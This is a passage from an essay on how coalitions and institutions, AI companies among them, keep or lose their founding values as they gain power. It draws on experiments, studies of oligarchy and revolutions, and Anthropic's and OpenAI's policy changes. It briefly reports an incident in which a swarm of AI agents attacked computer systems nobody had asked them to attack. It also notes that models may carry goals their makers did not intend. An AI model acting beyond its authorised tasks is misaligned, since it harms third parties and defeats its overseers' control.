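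The fighters are only loosely comparable to a real coalition because they attacked cooperators too, although they did more damage to defectors. An army that fought only defectors might protect cooperation better, but someone would have to supply it, and the simulation doesn't include such an army.

### Experiments on contests for power

A coalition also has to decide what each member gets, and members who compete for the largest share may stop cooperating. Yaroslav Rosokha, Xinxin Lyu, Denis Tverskoi and Sergey Gavrilets tested this in three experiments at Purdue University.

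In *Evolution of cooperation in the indefinitely repeated collective action with a contest*, Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2023) recruited 388 people for 26 sessions. In each round, players in groups of two or four chose between a safe 60 points and a joint project. In one version for two players, each got 90 points if both joined the project, and a player who joined alone got 40. After the first round, those who joined divided the project's output according to their "power", which depended on how much each had spent on it in the previous round. Players chose how much to spend in some sessions, while in others the computer took 10% of their earnings. After each round there was a 90% chance of another, and players changed groups at the end of each game.

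The nine treatments varied group size, the value of the project, the number of players it needed and the spending rule. Free spending reduced cooperation by 44 percentage points in the simplest analysis, and by 31 points in one that held inequality of power and players' earlier experience constant. The second figure may understate the effect, since free spending is one cause of that inequality. With free spending, cooperation was already about 20 points lower in the first round of each game, before anybody in the group had competed for power. Both sets of players took part in a contest, which complicates the comparison. The compulsory 10% also gave players an extra reason to join the project, as they had to pay for power whether they used it or not.

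A player who refused to join got 60 points however many others joined, so nobody could exploit a cooperator as a defector can in a prisoner's dilemma. The experiment is therefore better evidence about rivalry between possible partners than about arming against defectors.

Experiments like this can show how a rule changes behaviour, because similar people play under different rules, but they are much weaker evidence about a coalition with long-term aims. Players earned about $22 on average, kept their own winnings and began every game with equal power. Members of a coalition who all want the same clinics built have less reason to fight over who controls the money. But control over a real coalition can last for decades, so its members may compete much harder for it. Even in these games, players' views of what was appropriate explained nearly as much of the pattern in their choices as expected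 earnings did.

The second experiment tested the effect of letting players use existing power to gain more. *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality* (Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) compared two rules for groups of three, with 288 people in 16 sessions. Under one rule, power depended only on the latest spending, so two players with 60% and 40% of the power who spent equally would have equal power in the next round. Under the other, existing power multiplied the effect of spending, so they would stay at 60% and 40%. In half the sessions, each player was a pair of people who had to agree on every choice. The second rule lowered cooperation among individuals by about 22 percentage points overall and 27 from the fifth round onwards. Among pairs, it lowered cooperation by about 9 points overall and 12 from the fifth round onwards.

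Mutual cooperation was less stable than mutual defection. Across all treatments, players cooperated again 81% of the time after everyone had cooperated, and defected again 97% of the time after everyone had defected. Pairs cooperated about 14 points less than individuals when existing power gave no advantage, which is a reason to be cautious about applying results about individuals to parties or states.

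In the third experiment of *The Political Hare and the Stag Hunt*, Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024) tested a remedy by limiting what players could spend on power, while keeping the rule that power builds on itself. They recruited 144 people and used 48 from the second experiment for comparison.

| Limit on spending | Average rate of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| 50 points | 37% |
| 10 points | 73% |

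The high limit made no clear difference. Players often spent heavily in the first round, and one gained enough power to make the project unattractive to the others. With the low limit, most spent the full 10 points every round, so nobody got far ahead.

Other groups voted on whether to have a limit and, if so, how high it should be. About three quarters chose one, and the limits fell over time. Groups with a limit cooperated 63% of the time, compared with 27% for groups without one, but more cooperative people may have been more likely to vote for limits. A fairer comparison includes every group that had a vote, whatever it decided. These groups cooperated about 21 percentage points more than groups that played without limits or votes.

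The computer enforced whatever limit the players chose, and no outside enemy threatened them. A coalition could similarly limit how much its members spend on competing with each other, without limiting what it spends on defence. But whoever commands its army would hold power that the limit doesn't cover.

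## Whether a coalition keeps its values as it gains power

Whoever commands a coalition's army or runs its treasury can use it for something the founders never wanted. The saving models combined the chances of this and of defeat into a single yearly risk. A coalition can lose its purpose for several reasons, and a safeguard against one can make another worse.

### How a party forgets its clinics

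Suppose a party wins an election by promising to build clinics. Holding office may change its leaders' priorities. A minister who used to queue for treatment like everyone else now has a private doctor and rarely meets anyone who disagrees with her, so the clinics seem less urgent to her.

Winning also attracts ambitious people who would have joined any party with jobs to give away. Even if the founders never change their minds, the newcomers can eventually outvote them.

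Promotion can have the same effect even if nobody new joins. Suppose a tenth of the members care mainly about winning, and at each of four promotions they are twice as likely as other members to move up. They will then hold 64% of the top jobs, even though no individual's values have changed.

The founders also retire or die, and many of the successors who take over their offices and budget have never had to go without a clinic.

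A party that wants to protect its aims has to know whether the problem is that office changes its ministers, that careerists join, or that it promotes the wrong people. A term limit removes a minister before office has changed her much, but it also brings in her successor sooner. Strict admission rules keep careerists out but don't affect whom the party promotes.

### Conquering more than one can defend

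Habryka's essay *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, the counterpart to his argument for letting goodness expand, is mostly about newcomers and successors. In one of its stories, a scientist develops a framework that makes progress on the hardest questions of her day. Students, professors and company researchers rush to join her. Some find they can publish flashy results on easier, related problems, and others copy them. The founder dislikes conflict and doesn't think it is her job to stop them. Twenty years later, the original problems are still unsolved and most of the early scientists have left.

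Each recruit made the field better at solving problems but no better at resisting the incentives of academic life. Habryka thinks ambitious people often do harm this way, by uniting many small efforts to fix a real problem and then losing control of what they have built. He doesn't oppose all concentrations of power, but he wants anyone who plans one to work out how to protect it from corruption and enemies, and he doesn't accept "our members are good people" as a plan. His model is George Washington, who gave up personal power for a system that could defend his principles longer than he could.

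One reader pointed out that centralisation turns out to be a mistake in all of Habryka's invented stories, while his historical cases are less clear. Rome fell, for example, but many people had lived better during the long Roman peace.

Habryka applies the argument to his own field, AI safety. He guesses that more than half of its people, weighted by talent, work at the companies building the most advanced AI. He thinks the field's sense of how hard the problem is therefore depends heavily on what those companies want to believe. He also worries about effective altruism, where leaders change often and anyone who gains influence can get access to a lot of money. His alternative is a patchwork of existing disciplines, each thinking about AI in its own way. They would probably reason less well, but nobody could take them all over at once. Habryka knows the field closely, but these are his impressions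 and he offers no measurements.

Another participant in the discussion thought loosely organised groups were easier to capture than tightly organised ones. Spanish conquerors exploited rivalries among the peoples of the Americas, and the Persian Empire paid Greek cities to fight each other. A movement that follows its most fashionable thinker has no procedure for rejecting a bad one. Formal membership or something like courts might help, and Habryka agreed that these institutions could be an alternative to having less power.

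Both can be right, because a coalition's size and its organisation are separate. A hundred clubs with strict membership rules are hard to take over, since an intruder who captures one gets only a hundredth of the total, whereas anyone who wins over a single crowd with no rules controls all of it. But the clubs are easier to turn against one another, so they need some way to act together against an outside enemy.

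### What happened to socialist parties and trade unions

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels looked for rule by the few in the organisations that most opposed it, the European socialist parties. He focused mainly on the German Social Democrats, whom he knew from the inside. He reasoned that if even these parties could not stay democratic, other organisations had little chance.

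Michels argued that a party with hundreds of thousands of members can't decide everything at meetings, so it hires full-time officials. The officials learn how to run the party, and they control its newspapers and money. Most members are grateful to them and stay home from meetings. Many officials were once manual workers and don't want to go back to the factory, so they start to avoid anything that might endanger the organisation. Michels called this tendency the "iron law of oligarchy".

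In August 1914 the German Social Democrats in parliament voted to fund the war, after years of resolutions against militarism. The vote looks like an example of the caution Michels described, but many of the party's voters supported the war too. A small group can run a party and still do what its members want, so evidence of oligarchy doesn't by itself show value drift. Michels also had no comparison group, since he picked parties that fitted his argument.

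Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an exception to the iron law of oligarchy in *Union Democracy* (1956). The American printers' union had two internal parties that regularly replaced each other in office. Its officials earned little more than working printers, so losing an election did them little harm. Members also spent much of their free time together in clubs that the leaders did not control. The union shows that the law doesn't always hold, though few other unions shared these conditions.

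In *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman found that some local branches of American unions that had become cautious went back to aggressive organising, usually after an internal crisis and with pressure from the national union. New staff who had been activists elsewhere helped to bring about this change and revive the branches' old aims.

The broadest test is *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), in which Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill used complete records of 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write together, and found that the wikis became more oligarchic as they gained contributors. Shaw and Hill followed many groups over time, so their evidence for the effect of growth is better than Michels's. But wiki administrators have no salaries to protect, and nobody is forced to live under their rules, so we can learn more from the study about who takes control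 than about what they do with it.

### Experiments on the effects of power

Laboratory experiments can separate how power affects people from what kind of people seek it, because researchers assign power at random. Later research has not supported many of the best-known findings from these experiments.

In a 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to write about a time they had power over somebody, and others about a time somebody had power over them. Everyone then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Of those who had recalled having power, 33% drew it readable to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view. *Many Labs 3* (2016) repeated the experiment with students at 20 sites and did not find the effect.

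Research on "power posing" also mostly failed to replicate. A 2010 study of 42 people reported that standing in an expansive posture changed their hormone levels and made them take more risks. A team led by Eva Ranehill repeated it in 2015 with 200 people. The posture made them feel more powerful, but their hormone levels and willingness to take risks did not change.

Unlike those two methods, the experiments in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, gave people actual power. Leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers, and could take more for themselves even though this reduced the group's total. Among 478 participants, leaders with more followers, and leaders with more freedom to choose, were more likely to do this. In a second study with 240 participants, leaders who had scored as more honest beforehand behaved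 better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on.

This is the most relevant result for a power-first strategy because it suggests that choosing honest leaders isn't enough. But a leader in a laboratory personally keeps the money and has no cause to serve. The experiment shows that people take more when they can, which isn't quite the same as showing that their values change.

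### What revolutionaries did after they won

Revolutions provide evidence on a larger scale, but with much less control over other causes. In their 2011 book on civil resistance, Chenoweth and Stephan compared countries five years after successful campaigns. A country had a 57% chance of being a democracy if the campaign had been nonviolent, and less than a 6% chance if it had been violent.

Violent movements may govern with the commanders and secret organisations they needed to win. But peaceful campaigns may also be more common where democracy was already likely, and not every rebel group wanted democracy. The gaps in the data that affect the success rates also apply here.

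In *The Wartime Origins of Democratization* (2016), Reyko Huang argued that rebels who depend on ordinary civilians for food, money and recruits draw them into politics, and that these civilians then press for a say after the war. Rebels who live off foreign sponsors or valuable minerals create less of this pressure. A coalition that needs its supporters' help to win may therefore find it harder to ignore them later.

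Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way's *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) compares authoritarian governments since 1900 and finds that those that came out of violent social revolutions, such as the Soviet, Chinese and Cuban ones, survived much longer on average than the rest. Levitsky and Way argue that radical policies provoke attacks from powerful enemies at home and abroad, and that the governments that survive these attacks end up with united leaders, a loyal army and no remaining rivals.

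Some of these governments pursued parts of their original programme, such as land reform or mass education, for decades, but they did not keep their promise to hand power to the people in whose name they had taken it. The methods that kept them in office also removed anyone who could have held them to that promise, so a coalition shouldn't treat staying in power as a sign that it has kept its values.

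### Safety-minded AI developers

Some companies building advanced AI say they are doing so partly to make the technology safe. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company makes some of the most capable AI models while warning that such models could cause a catastrophe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, while building it too fast would be reckless. He proposes making safety something that companies compete on. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example from hiring. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He acknowledges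 a tension, because the method works best for the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

The blogger thezvi considers this a bad trade in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In his view, rivals copy Anthropic's speed along with its safeguards, and even Anthropic's safeguards are far from adequate. He adds that, by Amodei's account, a company can set an example from second place.

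In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. The company described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. In February 2026 the third version dropped this language.

Anthropic (2026) explained that it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals on which it would grade itself.

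Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably because the company kept its existing safeguards, and because they thought an honest statement of its limits was better than a promise it would not keep. They also agreed that a developer that slows down alone may fall behind less careful ones. But they warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return.

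Critics saw a pattern of Anthropic weakening its safety commitments. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released a model under its third level of safeguards without first defining the fourth as fully as it had promised in 2023. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked. After Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and relying on its own judgement instead.

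Whether the change counts as value drift depends partly on what Anthropic allowed for at the start. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third dropped the implied promise to pause. A company might revise its policy this way because it was learning what it could realistically promise, or because its priorities were slowly changing. In either case it could argue that "a less careful rival will get there first", which is the problem Buterin warned about with such arguments.

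Anthropic has since used its position to argue for a slower pace. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He cited the growing ability of AI to help build its successors, and a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

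Anthropic committed only to the first step on its own. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) called this a serious measure that no other laboratory had taken, but objected that letting outsiders watch does not itself slow development and that every real slowdown in the plan depended on others. *What happens when AI no longer needs us to improve* (Babu, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already given its reason in June, when it said that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in the lead.

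The essay had some influence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt the evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. By early December, however, thezvi reported that the companies had let evaluators in without giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would also slow some of its own work. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that he wanted the industry to wait 60 to 90 days. Amodei said the training delay had let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in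 its internal systems.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. The company had disclosed a delay to investors before it listed its shares on 19 November, and it had kept releasing products. Tech Trenches still believes that something was delayed, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Amodei defends the company's record by saying it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. He said it had held back one model, Mythos, from February to June, and had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by doing so.

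A delay that loses a company its lead is better evidence of its values than an essay. But a six-week delay is a small sacrifice for a company that remains among the leaders. A choice between safety and remaining among the leaders would be a stronger test, and in its 2026 policy Anthropic no longer states in advance which it would choose.

OpenAI faced a test of that kind in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman. It had begun in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that said it would not need to earn a financial return. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit, still under the non-profit board's control. After the dismissal, Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares, pressed for Altman's return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He was back in five days. Of the three directors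 who had voted to dismiss him and had not changed sides, two resigned.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman but could not make the company work without him. The board may not have been right to dismiss him, since it never fully explained its decision to the public. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

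In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose against its shareholders' interests, and ended the cap on investors' profits. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the board. Critics say the charity gave up the limits that made it different. Defenders answer that advanced AI needs far more money than donors would give, and that the non-profit now has both formal control and an enormous endowment. Both accounts fit what happened, because OpenAI needed money to stay influential and its investors gained a say in how it used that influence.

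### Safeguards, and what each protects against

Term limits protect against leaders who change in office, but they also remove a reason to behave well. Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row. In a 2011 study, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared audits of first-term and second-term mayors and found that those who could still run again misused 27% less public money. A coalition that limits its leaders' terms therefore needs some other way to hold them to account in their final term.

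Dividing power works best when one part can repair another. Suppose a coalition's council has a 3% chance each year of abandoning its aims. Over 50 years, that chance grows to 78%. If a second council faces the same risk and neither can correct the other, the chance that both are lost is still 61%. But if a sound council can replace a corrupted one within a year, both are lost only if they fail in the same year, which has about a 4% chance of happening over 50 years. This calculation assumes that the two fail independently. A rise in the share price that enriched both councils would undermine that assumption.

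Anthropic divides power in an unusual way. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust elects and removes a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly but can replace the directors. Once most of the founders have left, the board will split into three groups that serve three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

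These rules mainly protect the company from investors and other newcomers. They depend more heavily on the founders, whom the company describes in its filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* says that visionary chief executives have often ignored their investors to their own detriment. If power changes the founders, the trust is the main check on them, and OpenAI's experience suggests that a board also needs the staff's support.

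A binding commitment can hold leaders to a decision they made before they had much to lose. Anthropic could drop its pause pledge because it could rewrite its own policy. A law, or a contract that outsiders can enforce, would be harder to escape but also harder to correct. Williams and Freund report the company's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Fixed rules work better when someone other than the party they bind decides whether the conditions have been met.

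Outside audits have some of the best experimental support. In a 2007 study of more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, Benjamin Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% in randomly chosen villages. The share of spending that engineers could not account for fell by about eight percentage points. Some money still went missing in villages that knew they would be audited.

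An AI company's motives are harder to audit than a road, which engineers can dig up and measure, but auditors can check whether training began on the date the company gave or whether a safety team got the staff it was promised. They need access that the company can't withdraw when it dislikes the findings. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires independent review of a risk report only in narrow cases, and Williams and Freund conclude that the new system still depends largely on self-reporting. The embedded evaluators could fill part of that gap if they get the access they were offered.

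### Goals that a machine can copy exactly

Human institutions have to pass on their aims through people, who remember them imperfectly and have interests of their own. Shulman argued that digital agents could avoid this problem. A computer can store several copies of its instructions, compare them and correct any that differ, so it need not accumulate copying errors the way living things accumulate mutations.

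Suppose the Eudaimonians' instructions are a million bits long, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year. Once a year, the probe compares its copies and resets every bit to the majority value.

| Number of copies | Chance of a lasting error each year | Chance of one over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | Practically certain |
| 3 | 3 in a million | Practically certain |
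| 5 | 1 in 100 billion | 1% |
| 7 | 1 in 29 quadrillion | 1 in 29 million |

Five copies are enough to bring the yearly risk below one in 10 billion, as a billion-year wait would require. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently in each copy, so it doesn't cover an enemy who rewrites all of them or a design fault they share.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman extended the argument from probes to whole societies. They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and to run institutions that competently pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

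Written instructions alone would not be enough, because unforeseen cases will arise and later readers may distort their meaning. An institution could instead store whole AI systems that understood the original intentions, and consult those systems about new cases. If a working system drifted as it learned, the institution could restart it from a stored copy. Many copies in different places could check each other, like the two councils but with far more reliable members. The institution would still need enough power to deal with outside attackers, so the argument works best if the institution has no serious rivals or if the main powers set it up together.

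An error-correcting system that fixed values permanently would solve the problem of succession for a power-first coalition, but it would work equally well for a tyrant. The timing would also be crucial. A European government that had fixed its values in 1700 might have preserved slavery and the subjection of women. Its system would have treated abolition as a fault, because it could detect changes from the original values but not distinguish improvements from errors.

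A coalition could fix a procedure for changing its values instead of the values themselves. The procedure might require long deliberation, agreement among several independent groups and a chance to reverse the decision later. Shulman's suggestion that probes obey later orders would allow this. But whoever controls the procedure or sends the orders could then redirect the coalition and its probes, so the coalition again depends on people who may change, or on rules for choosing them.

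For exact copying to help, the original must also have the right goals. Developers can already copy an AI model perfectly, but Amodei writes that they understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside one. If training has given a model a goal that its makers did not intend, every exact copy will have that goal too.
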